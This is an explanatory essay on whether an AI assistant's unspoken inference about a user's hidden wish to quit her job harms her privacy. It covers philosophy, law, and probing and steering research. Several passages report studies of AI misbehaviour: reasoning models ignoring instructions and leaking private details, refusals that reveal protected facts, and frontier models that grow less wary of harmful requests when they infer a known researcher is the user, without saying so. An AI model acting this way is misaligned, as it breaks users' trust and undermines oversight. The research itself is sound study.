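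We could avoid this by looking at how far evidence about a particular person moves the estimate. Mara's questions moved the estimate for her from 0.1 to 0.9, a large change towards the truth. If another user was content and his questions moved the estimate for him from 0.1 to 0.01, the change would be smaller and he probably wouldn't mind it. Schneider similarly observes that people politely assume their colleagues are healthy and that their colleagues' parents are not murderers. Merely confirming such an assumption seems to take away little or no privacy.

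### When does an estimate resemble a belief?

A belief about Mara has to represent something about her, which evidence alone doesn't do. The questions in her chat log are evidence that she wants to leave her job, but the log doesn't believe that she does. An entry in her profile that reads "wants to leave job: 0.9" is closer to a belief because it can be wrong about her, but a spreadsheet can contain the same entry, and spreadsheets don't have beliefs. The estimate may also be unlabeled and spread across a neural network, where an engineer could recover it only by training another program to look for it. Recovering it wouldn't show that the network had formed a belief about Mara, because the network might have held only the information from which the second program worked out the estimate.

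Beliefs also guide what people do. Leo never acts on his belief that Mara wants to leave, but he would hesitate if someone asked whether to put her in charge of a two-year project. An estimate that the assistant would draw on if Mara asked for career advice has a similar role, unlike a line in a log file that no program opens. But the more readily a system would consult an estimate, the harder it is to be sure that the estimate will stay unused, even as it comes to resemble a belief more closely. It is therefore hard to claim both that the assistant believes Mara's secret and that it will certainly never use it.

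It may also matter whether anyone conscious holds the belief. Part of what Mara dreads is that her father will look at her across the office and see someone who is leaving. If no conscious observer holds the machine's estimate, it seems not to expose her in that way. Some philosophers would reply that a state can be a belief because of what it does, whether or not it belongs to a conscious subject. Even if they are right, a person who wants to hide something might reasonably care more about conscious observers than about other kinds.

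The company itself could also be the one that knows, since Munch notes that groups as well as individuals can inquire and know things. A firm knows its employees' bank details even when nobody there has them in mind, because its payroll software uses them every month. By that standard, the company knows that Mara wants to leave if its systems rely on the estimate, but not if nothing uses it. An access theorist who accepts this could conclude that Mara had lost privacy to the company even though nobody had read anything about her.

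Losing privacy to the assistant or the company would not by itself show that either had wronged her. Leo knows the same thing and probably hasn't wronged her. The accounts on which a belief itself can wrong someone are also harder to apply to software. On Marušić and White's account, a belief wrongs a person by failing to show the regard that the believer owes her, so the assistant would have to be able to owe people regard. A complaint against the people who built it is easier to make. Engelmann and Nissenbaum, for example, object to inferring complicated traits from barely relevant data, and a user could raise that objection with a model's designers without assuming that the model believes anything.

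### An operator who could ask

Suppose an engineer at the company can type in a question and get a list of users who probably want to leave their jobs, but he has never done so. On the access account, Mara still has her privacy with respect to him, because he knows nothing about her. Some philosophers think that a forgetful man's notebook can hold his beliefs if he trusts it and consults it all the time. The same reasoning might apply to an engineer who ran the query every morning, but not to one who has never run it.

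The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks people have a right to *robust* privacy, which has to survive some changes in circumstances. As Munch reports her view, someone violates this right if he secures a position from which he can invade a person's privacy and intends to do so now, later or in some possible situation. A company that built the query tool in case it ever wanted to know who was leaving would probably meet this condition. Munch objects with the case of Sophia, who buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda but never does. He thinks Sophia hasn't violated Miranda's right, because she has acquired the means to inquire but has not begun inquiring. Schneider has a similar doubt about a woman who would read her roommate's diary if they fell out but hasn't yet.

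Munch's distinction treats two software companies differently, though Mara would have little reason to prefer one over the other. The first calculates an estimate about Mara in advance and stores it, while the second stores only her questions and calculates the estimate when someone asks for it. The second company resembles Sophia with her unused device. The first is more like Barrack with his footage, except that it has also analysed the evidence it gathered. Yet an engineer at either company could learn Mara's secret with one query. Munch could answer that a right restricts what others do, and that the first company has done more. That is a fair answer about the right, but Mara may care more about who can ask for the estimate and whether she would find out if they did.

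Once the engineer runs the query and reads Mara's name, she has lost privacy to him under the access account and under Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's and Menges's versions of the control account. If he asks only how many users probably want to leave, he still knows nothing about Mara.

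## Does the mind have a protection that other private facts lack?

Suppose the engineer's query returned Mara's bank balance along with the estimate that she wants to leave the firm. A thief could do more with the balance, but many people in her position would mind the estimate more. The access and control accounts don't distinguish between the two, since both are information about her. If thoughts and wants have a protection of their own, she might have a complaint about the estimate that those accounts don't cover.

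### Why a want might matter more than a bank balance

Marmor bases the right to privacy on people's interest in self-presentation, which depends heavily on which feelings and wants they show. In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis about software that recognises emotions, Prégent (2026) imagines Marie, a surgeon who stays calm at work during a bitter custody dispute. One morning the hospital's monitors flag her as not emotionally ready to operate and lock her out of signing orders. Her colleagues start to see her composure as fake. The monitors have made it impossible for her to keep her roles as surgeon and divorcing parent apart. The example gives a good reason to protect feelings, but it doesn't fully distinguish them from financial facts, since people also manage what others think they earn.

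Wants also differ from bank balances because they are often unfinished. Mara may have looked up flats partly to find out whether the idea of moving appealed to her. To try out a want like this, people need to be able to drop it without anyone holding them to it. In another of Prégent's examples, Alfred wears glasses and a watch that track his stress. At a dinner with friends, his phone announces an "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is speaking, and two guests see it. Alfred has done nothing, and might have let the feeling pass. The notification took away his chance to do so in private. If the watch had recorded the 87% and shown it to nobody, the guests would have treated him as they did before.

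The oldest ground for protecting the mind is the idea of an inner forum, where people can think freely before they speak or act and no authority may intrude. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) quotes the neuroethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who wants the skull to be "a domain of absolute privacy" that not even a court order could open. But the traditional threats to the inner forum are coercion and punishment. An estimate that Mara never hears about does neither, and she goes on thinking about leaving as she would have otherwise.

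Freedom of thought also may not give anyone a claim against being understood. In *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, Rainey (2023) argues that it is a *privilege* rather than a *claim-right*, a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A claim-right puts someone else under a duty, so if an author has a claim to credit for her work, anyone who uses it must credit her. A privilege means only that others have no right to stop you. On this view, nobody may forbid Mara to want to leave, but it doesn't follow that anyone must refrain from working out that she does.

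Rainey's main argument is that it is hard to say what duties other people could have towards someone's mind. For example, they can't have a duty never to mislead that person, because they would have to know everything to fulfil it. This is less of a problem for mental privacy, since a duty not to pry is much easier to state and fulfil. But Mara would need an argument for that duty, and her freedom to think what she likes doesn't provide one.

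### A right against reading the brain

Ienca and Andorno propose a human right to mental privacy, alongside rights to cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. A columnist for Discover thought the scheme could be simpler and compared it to computer file permissions, with mental privacy restricting "read access" to the brain and the rights against unwanted changes restricting "write access".

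Ienca and Andorno think brain data need special protection because people can't filter them. Someone setting up a website can decide whether to include her phone number, but she can't choose which brain signals to release. A device may pick up signals that she doesn't control or even know about. The information is also hard to separate from its source, so Ienca and Andorno want to protect the neural activity itself as well as the records of it.

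The right Ienca and Andorno propose covers brain information recorded by a "neurodevice", and Mara's assistant records none. They accept that interrogators and polygraph operators breached mental privacy long before brain scanners existed. But they think those methods, which relied on speech, behaviour and bodily signs, were often too inaccurate to justify conclusions about what someone was thinking. Their inaccuracy is a weak reason to leave out a program that can compare months of someone's messages with those of millions of other people. Ienca later widened the right to cover mental information inferred from other kinds of data.

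The more the right covers, the harder it is to keep it strong. Wolpe can call his protection absolute because the skull is a clear boundary that people rarely have reason to cross. An absolute right against every inference about a person's mind would forbid Leo from noticing that Mara was unhappy, whatever his reasons. Ienca and Andorno compare mental privacy with other privacy rights, which give way to sufficiently important public interests, and think a court might be justified in ordering a brain scan of someone suspected of a serious crime.

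### Ryberg's challenge

People constantly infer each other's thoughts and feelings from faces, voices and words. Psychologists call this ability "theory of mind", and social life would be impossible without it. In *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy* (2017), the philosopher Jesper Ryberg argues that this ability creates a problem for any right to mental privacy. If you see someone eat a biscuit and a minute later hear her deny it to someone else, you know that she is lying, whether or not she wants you to, and you haven't wronged her. Anyone who thinks a machine would violate her right by finding out the same thing has to explain what the machine does differently.

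Ryberg argues only that nobody has described a right to mental privacy that forbids a mind-reading machine's inferences and permits everyday ones. Using such a machine might still be wrong for many other reasons, such as the force needed to keep an unwilling person in a scanner. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel raise a similar objection to a right to mental integrity. They argue that it would demand too much, since people have no general duty not to interpret each other's minds. Aas replies to them in *In defence of mental integrity*.

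*Neural Data and Mental Privacy* answers that a practice can be common and still be wrong, as murder is. This misses Ryberg's premise, which is that everyday mind reading is innocent, not merely common. People who notice that a friend is sad don't think they have done anything wrong, even something forgivable. Rumbold and Wilson could reject the premise more directly, since they already accept that Holmes infringes Annabel's right by deducing her secret at a party, but few people would agree with them.

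Another option is that people permit everyday mind reading by taking part in social life. In *Is mind-reading an intrusion?*, Bumbăcea imagines a colleague who can tell from tiny cues what everyone in the office feels. One morning the colleague remarks that you are still thinking about a cactus the office got rid of three weeks ago. This seems intrusive. But if mind reading always required explicit permission, people would have to text their friends to ask before imagining how their day had gone. Bumbăcea suggests that someone who says "I like philosophy" allows others to imagine what she feels about it, because they can't otherwise understand what she means.

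In Mara's case, this suggests a limited licence. By asking how long a notice period runs, she allows the assistant to consider why she wants to know, as far as answering requires. She may not be allowing it to keep a running estimate of whether she will leave. But Bumbăcea finds it hard to say where such licences end. If everything people do in public grants one, the perfect mind reader does nothing wrong. The licence also depends on whether people can waive rights without meaning to, which is disputed, so it can't settle what is different about machines.

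### Accuracy and means

Ryberg objects to the view that machines violate mental privacy because they are more accurate than people. He points out that no method is infallible, so a defender of this view has to choose a level of accuracy at which mind reading becomes a violation, and any choice seems arbitrary. Besides, people are sometimes very accurate, as in the biscuit case, and brain scanners often aren't.

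Ordinary conversation can reveal more than a brain scan. Ienca and Andorno cite a 2005 study in which researchers linked to a company that sold lie detection by brain scan claimed a reliability of around 90%. Suppose a scan for the wish to leave a job flagged 90% of those who wanted to leave and 10% of those who were content. A positive result would multiply the odds that someone wanted to leave by 9. If one person in ten wants to leave, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a credence of only 0.5. Two of Mara's questions would have the same effect, and she asked four. If accuracy were what mattered, her typed questions would therefore threaten her privacy more than the scan would.

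A scanner measures something like blood flow, which researchers then have to interpret with statistics and a theory of the brain. This weakens the argument that the scan is worse because it reads the mind directly. Ryberg adds that saying one method examines the brain and the other examines behaviour only restates the difference, without explaining why it matters morally.

*Neural Data and Mental Privacy* gives two reasons why the mind might have special protection. The first is that brain data may reveal processes that never show in behaviour. The second is that neuroscience may eventually show that everyday categories such as belief and desire correspond to nothing real, in which case only brain-reading devices could reveal what is actually in the mind. The second argument would leave Mara with nothing to complain about, because "wants to leave" is one of those everyday categories. The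 first is more plausible, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that has only her words.

Some sceptics argue that nobody can violate mental privacy, since only Mara can feel her wish to leave. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* replies that others can still learn the content of a mental state without sharing the experience. This seems right, because Mara is trying to hide *that* she wants to leave, and the assistant can estimate this without any idea of how it feels. Bumbăcea thinks that someone who also imagines the feeling in detail intrudes further, which would make a perceptive friend more intrusive than the assistant.

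### Scale

A colleague may pick up a few things about Mara, while a machine could in principle monitor everything she says. Ryberg doubts that the amount of information can separate permissible from impermissible mind reading. Permitting two minutes of mind reading but forbidding two and a half would be arbitrary, and any limit low enough to restrict machines would also restrict people who spend their lives together.

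Prégent answers that small improvements can add up to a change in kind even if nobody can say when it happened. A mobile phone was mainly a telephone, whereas a smartphone is a computer on which calls are a minor function, and no single improvement turned one into the other. This is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since many real distinctions have vague boundaries. But Prégent's argument concerns an idealised machine that reads everyone's emotions perfectly, everywhere and in real time. In a world full of such machines, people might well be unable to manage how they appeared to others, though an assistant that is 90% confident about one user and tells nobody is very different from such a machine.

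Scale also doesn't easily explain why *Mara* has a complaint. The assistant's estimate about her would be the same if she were its only user. Legislators have more reason to worry about the company than about Leo because the assistant models millions of other people, but that doesn't obviously make Mara's case worse.

Prégent reports that Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold, critics of Ryberg's earlier work on security cameras, argued that a state camera differs from a neighbour at a window because the state can coerce people and keep what it records. Ryberg replied that this doesn't show that the camera violates anyone's privacy. His reply may be too narrow for Mara's purposes, since an act can wrong someone without violating their privacy. But the critics' point is largely about what a powerful observer might do with the information, so it is a weaker objection to an estimate that nobody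 will use.

### The ability to hide

People can often limit what others infer about them by choosing what to say and do. According to *Neural Data and Mental Privacy*, profiling threatens this ability because it relies on details whose significance people can't anticipate. It cites a 2013 study in which Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes to predict attributes such as sexual orientation, political views and drug use. Monteiro and colleagues' tool for drawing conclusions from chat histories suggests that an assistant has much richer material than likes.

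Ryberg replies that people often can't hide from each other either. They blush, tremble and give themselves away to other bus passengers without knowing they're being watched. But someone in a brain scanner can spoil the image by moving her tongue, or can think about something else. So a right based on control would forbid some innocent glances and permit some forced scans.

Prégent avoids much of this objection by asking only whether trying to hide an emotion can make a difference, not whether it succeeds. Someone who blushes can still laugh it off, and the people watching may be unsure what the blush meant. A perfect emotion reader would make her efforts pointless. Prégent thinks a technology violates a person's right to emotional privacy when it defeats her ability to manage which emotions show. The right isn't violated when she fails to use that ability well or meets an unusually perceptive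 person.

Whether the assistant defeats Mara's ability to hide depends on the evidence it uses. If she had thought of it as a listener, she could have kept her four questions to herself. Suppose instead that it had based its estimate on the hours at which she wrote and how often she called the firm "we". Her lifetime of practice in hiding things from people wouldn't help, because no colleague would notice these patterns and she wouldn't know what to change. She would have a better complaint in this case, and the difference between machines and people seems real.

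This difference does not separate all machines from all people, though, because Sherlock Holmes also draws conclusions from details that nobody thinks to hide. Prégent excuses human perceptiveness as a normal part of social life, but a person who meets Holmes is as unable to hide as one who uses the assistant. If the ability to hide is what matters, it is hard to see why only machines can violate the right. One could accept that Holmes violates it too, but then the right would restrict a skill that most people admire.

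The assistant also takes away less than Prégent's machines do. Marie can no longer hide her distress from her colleagues, and Alfred can no longer hide his desire from the other guests. If the assistant never uses its estimate, Mara can still hide her wish from her father and everyone else she works with, though not from the assistant.

### Mutuality

In conversation, mind reading usually goes both ways. If Leo looks surprised when Mara asks about notice periods, she can see it and say she was asking for a cousin. Prégent describes human recognition of emotion as part of such an exchange, in which people misread, correct and respond to one another. A machine that classifies emotions makes a diagnosis instead. The assistant's estimate of Mara can rise from 0.5 to 0.75 without any change in its manner, so she has no chance to correct or mislead it.

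Mutuality can't be a requirement for all mind reading, because someone who notices that a passenger on a bus is sad doesn't wrong him, even if the passenger never looks up. Mutuality seems to matter more when two parties are already dealing with each other. But the assistant could restore it only by telling Mara what it had concluded or letting her see it. So a critic who objects to one-sidedness is partly objecting to the assistant's silence, which is otherwise the main point in its favour.

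Bumbăcea describes another way one-sidedness can matter. People invite closeness with friends by sharing their feelings, which they can do only if the friends don't already know what they feel. Some theologians have argued that God limits his knowledge of people's minds so that they can share their thoughts with him. If Leo has already guessed Mara's secret, he has taken away her chance to confide it to him. This is a real loss between friends, but she loses much less if an assistant already knows, unless she thinks of it as a friend too.

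Bumbăcea goes on to suggest that the problem with the perfect mind reader may be her attitude. She may treat other people's feelings as a puzzle or an entertainment, whereas someone who wonders about a friend's sadness because she cares about him does nothing wrong. That would explain why the same inference can seem kind in one person and creepy in another. This explanation also avoids Ryberg's challenge, since it doesn't rely on a right. If we applied it to the assistant, we would ask why the company built a program that estimates such things.

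### Where the law draws the line

The strongest legal wording protects freedom of thought. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the states that have ratified it, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit how people manifest their beliefs, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, wrote in 1993 that the article "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought itself (quoted in Rainey). The Committee added that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

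That rule forbids forcing people to reveal their thoughts, but it doesn't forbid inferring them. It would protect Mara from an official who forced her to say whether she wanted to leave, but nobody forced her to ask her questions. The treaty also places its duties on governments, so she couldn't simply invoke it against a software company.

Brain scans are a harder case, because they might reveal a thought without making anyone state it. Under the related right not to incriminate oneself, the European Court of Human Rights distinguishes answers to questions from evidence that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood. Ienca and Andorno think it is unclear which of these a recorded thought resembles. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* concludes that European human rights law doesn't prohibit all brain reading without consent in criminal justice.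 If some forced scans may be lawful, human rights law is unlikely to forbid a calculation based on questions that someone typed freely.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for respect for the inviolability of the human mind, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. It mainly covers neurotechnology devices and how people use them. It isn't binding, so Mara couldn't enforce its principles even where they would support her.

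California's neural-data law, which took effect in 2025, excludes her case more explicitly. It adds neural data to the sensitive information whose use and disclosure consumers can limit. It defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A headset recording of Mara's brain activity while she read a job advertisement would therefore qualify, but the assistant's estimate would not, however accurate. Even for neural data, the law mainly restricts what a business does with the data and doesn't forbid drawing conclusions from them.

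The European Union's AI Act comes closest to forbidding inference itself. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for law enforcement. The bans cover selling or using a system for these purposes, so a company can breach them even if nobody reads the results. Marie's hospital would have to rely on the safety exception.

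But the Act's protection also depends on how the inference is made. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban on inferring emotions to systems that use biometric data. The content of a typed message isn't biometric, though the rhythm of someone's typing can be. So an employer who used typing rhythm to detect unhappy staff might break the law, while one who used software to read their messages for the same purpose would not breach this ban. Mara's wish to leave isn't on the list of sensitive traits, and may not count as an emotion either. General data-protection law also has gaps, because data about emotions don't always fall into its specially protected categories, as Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* points out.

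According to the trade publication PYMNTS, Bouchagiar goes further and proposes a human right to "opacity", which would stop governments from accessing emotions that people can't see in one another, including unconscious ones. This right would avoid Ryberg's challenge because it would protect only what everyday mind reading can't reach. For the same reason, it wouldn't protect any wish Leo could infer over lunch.

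## Can a system hold an inference without letting it shape what it does?

Mara's complaint looks weak partly because the assistant does nothing with its estimate, but such a system is easier to assume than to build. The software that estimates whether she wants to leave the firm may also write her replies, and the estimate could affect which topics it brings up or how it words a letter, even though nobody designed it to. This is called *behavioural leakage*, in which an inference shows in what its holder says or does without any decision to use it.

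### What would it take for an estimate to do nothing?

Checking whether the assistant's estimate predicts its replies any better than Mara's messages do would not show whether the estimate shapes those replies. The assistant computes the estimate from the messages, so someone who had them and fully understood the software could already work out both the estimate and how likely each reply was. Learning the estimate would tell him nothing new, even if the assistant used it before writing every word, so every system would pass this test.

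Comparing different users has the opposite problem. Users with high estimates get more replies about notice periods than users with low ones, but they also ask about notice periods more often. The replies would differ even if the assistant ignored its estimates.

To find out whether the estimate itself makes a difference, someone has to change it and leave the messages alone. Let $M$ stand for the user's messages, $E$ for the estimate, and $Y$ for what the system does. The estimate is unused if, for any messages $m$ and any two values $e$ and $e'$,

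$$P(Y \mid M=m,\ do(E=e)) = P(Y \mid M=m,\ do(E=e')).$$

The notation $do(E=e)$, from the study of causation, means someone sets the estimate to $e$ from outside instead of letting the system compute it. The definition compares probabilities because chatbots choose their words partly at random. In Mara's case, an auditor would take her conversation, change the 0.9 to 0.1, have the assistant answer again many times, and see whether it gave any answer more or less often. $Y$ has to include everything other people or programs can observe, such as refusals and advertisements as well as the text of the replies.

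A system can hold an inference without letting it affect its replies if the inference is stored in a log file that no program opens. If the inference is an estimate inside the model that writes the replies, an auditor can only rule out effects above a certain size. Suppose the assistant mentions career topics in 20% of its replies when the estimate is set to 0.1 and in 30% when it is set to 0.9. The auditor would need about 300 replies at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the rates were 20% and 21%, the auditor would need more than 25,000 at each setting.

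### Changing the estimate from inside

Researchers can run a rough version of this test on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In an early example, Chen, Wu and colleagues studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot released by Meta (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). As a chatbot reads a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers, called internal states, and uses them to calculate the next word. The researchers used language models to write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a specified age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that each predict one of these attributes from the internal states. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

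A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal states, and the model might not use it. So Chen and colleagues also altered those states, a technique called *steering*. For example, they pushed the states towards high or low socioeconomic status while keeping the user's question the same. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then had another model, GPT-4, match each pair of answers to the settings that produced them. It was correct on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute.

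A user would not notice some of the changes. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues pushed its picture of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. They also let 19 people see and change the chatbot's picture of them. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days.

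These results show that the attributes can shape a chatbot's answers, but not how much they do in ordinary conversations. Chen and colleagues chose questions likely to reveal an effect and compared opposite extremes, such as an older adult with an adolescent. They also tested an early chatbot, though Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, later found similar representations of users in several open-weight chatbots.

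Steering is also an imperfect way to set an estimate to a chosen value. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an attempt to approximate what would happen if a hidden attribute changed. Steering may change other things too, and those might be what changed the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the researchers may have steered in the wrong place.

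In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the alteration more precise, using three newer open-weight models and 13 attributes. After each conversation, they had the model answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers. Inserting these numbers into a copy of the model that had never seen the conversation made the copy answer the questions in the same way. The numbers act as an estimate of the user that researchers can edit.

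In the Llama model tested, editing the 128 numbers changed 78% of the answers about the target attribute. Applying the same method to the full internal state changed 21%, and a random edit of the same size changed 13%. But editing the 128 numbers also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. If a model recommended cheaper hotels after someone lowered its estimate of a user's income, a change in its estimate of her education might be partly responsible.

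The 78% figure concerns the model's answers to questions about the user, not how it treats her. But Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the intent a model attributed to the user changed whether it refused the same harmful request. This result is the most relevant to Mara because an intent is something a person wants, and people often hide what they want. A model whose refusals depend on what it has inferred the user wants is using that inference, even if the inference never appears in its answers.

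### Can a user find out by asking?

Mara might not find out what the assistant thinks she wants by asking it, because an estimate may affect replies without being mentioned. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) shows why. The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three open-weight models. Some conversations covered neutral topics, while in others the simulated user gave no personal details but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a particular group.

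When the simulated user then asked directly about her own age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. But in conversations with stereotypically Asian content, a probe of the internal states of Google's Gemma model classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For the Llama model, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When such a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from her own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although she had never said where she was from.

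The story doesn't prove that an estimate of her race caused this. She had mentioned foods such as miso soup, which a model might associate with Korean street food without estimating her race. Only an intervention could separate the two explanations. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried one, steering the models towards a state in which they had no information about the user. This generally made answers to such indirect requests mention the stereotyped group even more often. Either the steering failed to remove the estimate, or the answers depended on the topics themselves.

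Users' statements about themselves did not always correct the inference. In other conversations, the simulated user stated her group at the start but then discussed topics associated with a different one. Probes showed Llama assigning the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. When the researchers steered the models towards the group she had named, their internal states and answers mostly followed. So a model can hold a more accurate picture of someone even when her statement alone isn't enough to produce it. Mara's case is different because her statement that she is content is false, and the topics she raises are a better guide.

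Small open-weight models are convenient to test, but most people use larger ones. An analysis of *user awareness in frontier models* examined how some of the most capable current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, behave when they infer that the user is a particular, well-known AI researcher. Some reported less confidence about their own behaviour and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects varied between models and between researchers, and the models rarely acknowledged them in their reasoning. Although the analysis tested inferences about identity rather than concealed preferences, it suggests that newer models can also respond to an inference without mentioning it.

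Less is known about how such inferences affect people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalising language models, told the model to use what participants had stated about themselves and not to speculate further. It describes the effects of inferred attributes as an important gap in research.

### Reasoning that nobody was meant to read

Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. A company might hope that a secret could appear in the trace without reaching the reply. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested this with fictional user profiles containing details such as name, age and health conditions. Each test required the model to decide whether a detail was appropriate to share, for instance when booking a restaurant. The researchers instructed it to replace private details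 in its reasoning with placeholders.

The eight reasoning models mostly ignored this. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces contained at least one real private detail. Stray reasoning also appeared in 5.55% of answers on average, and in 26.4% for the worst model, though these figures include reasoning that contained nothing private. When made to reason for longer, the models put more private details in their traces but revealed fewer in their answers.

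Green and colleagues also edited the traces, using another program to replace each private detail with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. On average, this made the models about 3 percentage points better at withholding what they should, but about 8 points worse at sharing what they should. So for most of the models, the details in the trace were affecting the answer.

In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) found something similar with more recent models. He gave chatbots fictional records about several people, like those a hospital or tax office might hold, and told them not to share one person's data with another. In 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, protected details appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.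 Other people may see those details, since some interfaces display the reasoning and some companies keep it in logs.

*Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, reports that the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen models generally leaked more than the ordinary versions. But it concludes from a comparison of two small Qwen models that reasoning doesn't by itself determine how much a model leaks. Models that completed more of their task also tended to leak more.

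In all three studies, the researchers supplied the private facts, whereas Mara's assistant inferred hers. A model might treat its own guess about Mara more or less carefully than a fact in a file. But if a model can't keep a detail that its instructions label private out of its reasoning, it seems unlikely to be more careful with a conclusion that nobody has labelled.

### How much could an onlooker learn?

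Even a small influence on each reply can reveal an inference to someone who sees many replies. Suppose a colleague can see the assistant's replies to Mara's routine requests for letters and spreadsheets, but not her questions about notice periods and flats. He initially thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants to leave. The assistant mentions career topics in 30% of its replies to people it has inferred want to leave, and in 20% of its replies to everyone else. For simplicity, assume that its inferences are always correct, each reply is independent of the others, and the colleague knows both rates, perhaps from seeing replies to many other users.

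Each reply that mentions careers multiplies the odds that Mara wants to leave by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. Each reply that doesn't mention them multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. If 3 of 10 replies mention careers, the combined factor is $1.5^3 \times 0.875^7$, or about 1.33. The odds go from 1:9 to about 1.33:9, so the colleague's credence rises only to about 0.13. If 30 of 100 replies mention careers, that factor is raised to the tenth power, which gives about 16.7. His credence is then about 0.65, although he has never seen the estimate or the questions behind it.

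The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Replies in a real conversation tend to stay on one subject, so a hundred replies about the same spreadsheet would provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. The size of the influence matters even more. If the rates were 21% and 20%, the colleague would need to see about 9,000 replies, with 21% of them mentioning careers, to reach a confidence of 0.65. He also can't learn more from the replies than the assistant has worked out. If one in ten of the people it flags is content, he should be no more than 0.9 confident about Mara, even if he is certain that it has flagged her.

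Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied a real version of this problem, in which an AI agent deals with outsiders on a user's behalf. An outsider, such as a service provider, might make ordinary requests and see only what the agent says and does. If the agent picks vegetarian restaurants and later vegetarian catering, though nobody specified a diet, the outsider has good reason to think the user is vegetarian. Li and colleagues' method for drawing such conclusions scored more than six times as high as the best existing attack they compared it with, and it also worked on commercial memory services. They point out that a system may store a preference and never retrieve it, or retrieve it without changing its response, so storage alone doesn't expose a user in this way.

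Advertising can leak an inference more slowly. An advertiser may be able to target people by an interest that a platform has inferred, and then see by name who reacts to the advertisement. Each reaction is weak evidence about that person. Li (2026) simulated this in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, using artificial users whose sensitive traits were known in advance. After 160 campaigns, an attacker shown one random user with the trait and one without it could pick out the one who had it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the simulated platform reported only totals, this evidence about individuals disappeared. The simulation doesn't measure how often advertisers do this, but it shows how a platform that uses its inferences to sell advertising could leak them to advertisers without ever deciding to disclose one.

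### Avoiding the subject

If the assistant stopped mentioning careers to Mara as a precaution once it had inferred her secret, this change in behaviour would give her away much faster than hinting would. Suppose it mentions careers in 20% of its replies to other people but never to people who want to leave. Each reply to Mara that doesn't mention careers then multiplies the colleague's odds that she wants to leave by 1/0.80, or 1.25. After 10 such replies, his credence has risen from 0.10 to 0.51, and after 20 it is about 0.91.

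People make the same mistake. If Leo used to ask Mara every week how work was going and suddenly stops, someone who knows them both may wonder what he has found out.

Otroshi Shahreza observed this pattern in a chatbot. A logged-in user asked whether someone else in the records had a mental-health diagnosis, which the chatbot had instructions not to reveal. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis but only 25% of those who didn't. For most people without one, it answered "no". A refusal therefore multiplied the odds of a diagnosis by 3, making it as strong a piece of evidence as each of Mara's questions was about her. The model looked up the diagnosis in its reasoning before deciding whether to refuse, so its refusals depended on the fact they were meant to protect.

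To avoid this, a chatbot has to refuse equally often whatever the record contains. Refusing every such question would work, but it would also turn away users who have a good reason to ask. Mara's assistant would similarly have to keep mentioning careers in 20% of its replies. This is difficult because an assistant trying to be tactful has a reason to treat her differently. Being discreet often means knowing which subjects to avoid, but an observer who knows how a person usually behaves can learn from what that person avoids.

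### Would a separate store help?

The company could instead move the estimate out of the assistant and into a locked database. The stored estimate would then pass the test for non-use, since changing it from 0.9 to 0.1 would not change any reply. But Mara's four questions would still be in her conversation history, and if the model that answers her can read them, it can arrive at 0.9 again. The inference might therefore still shape every reply, even if the stored estimate is never used.

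Many chatbots let users view and delete stored memories, as Monteiro and colleagues note. But deleting a stored conclusion does little if the facts that support it remain, because the system can draw the conclusion again.

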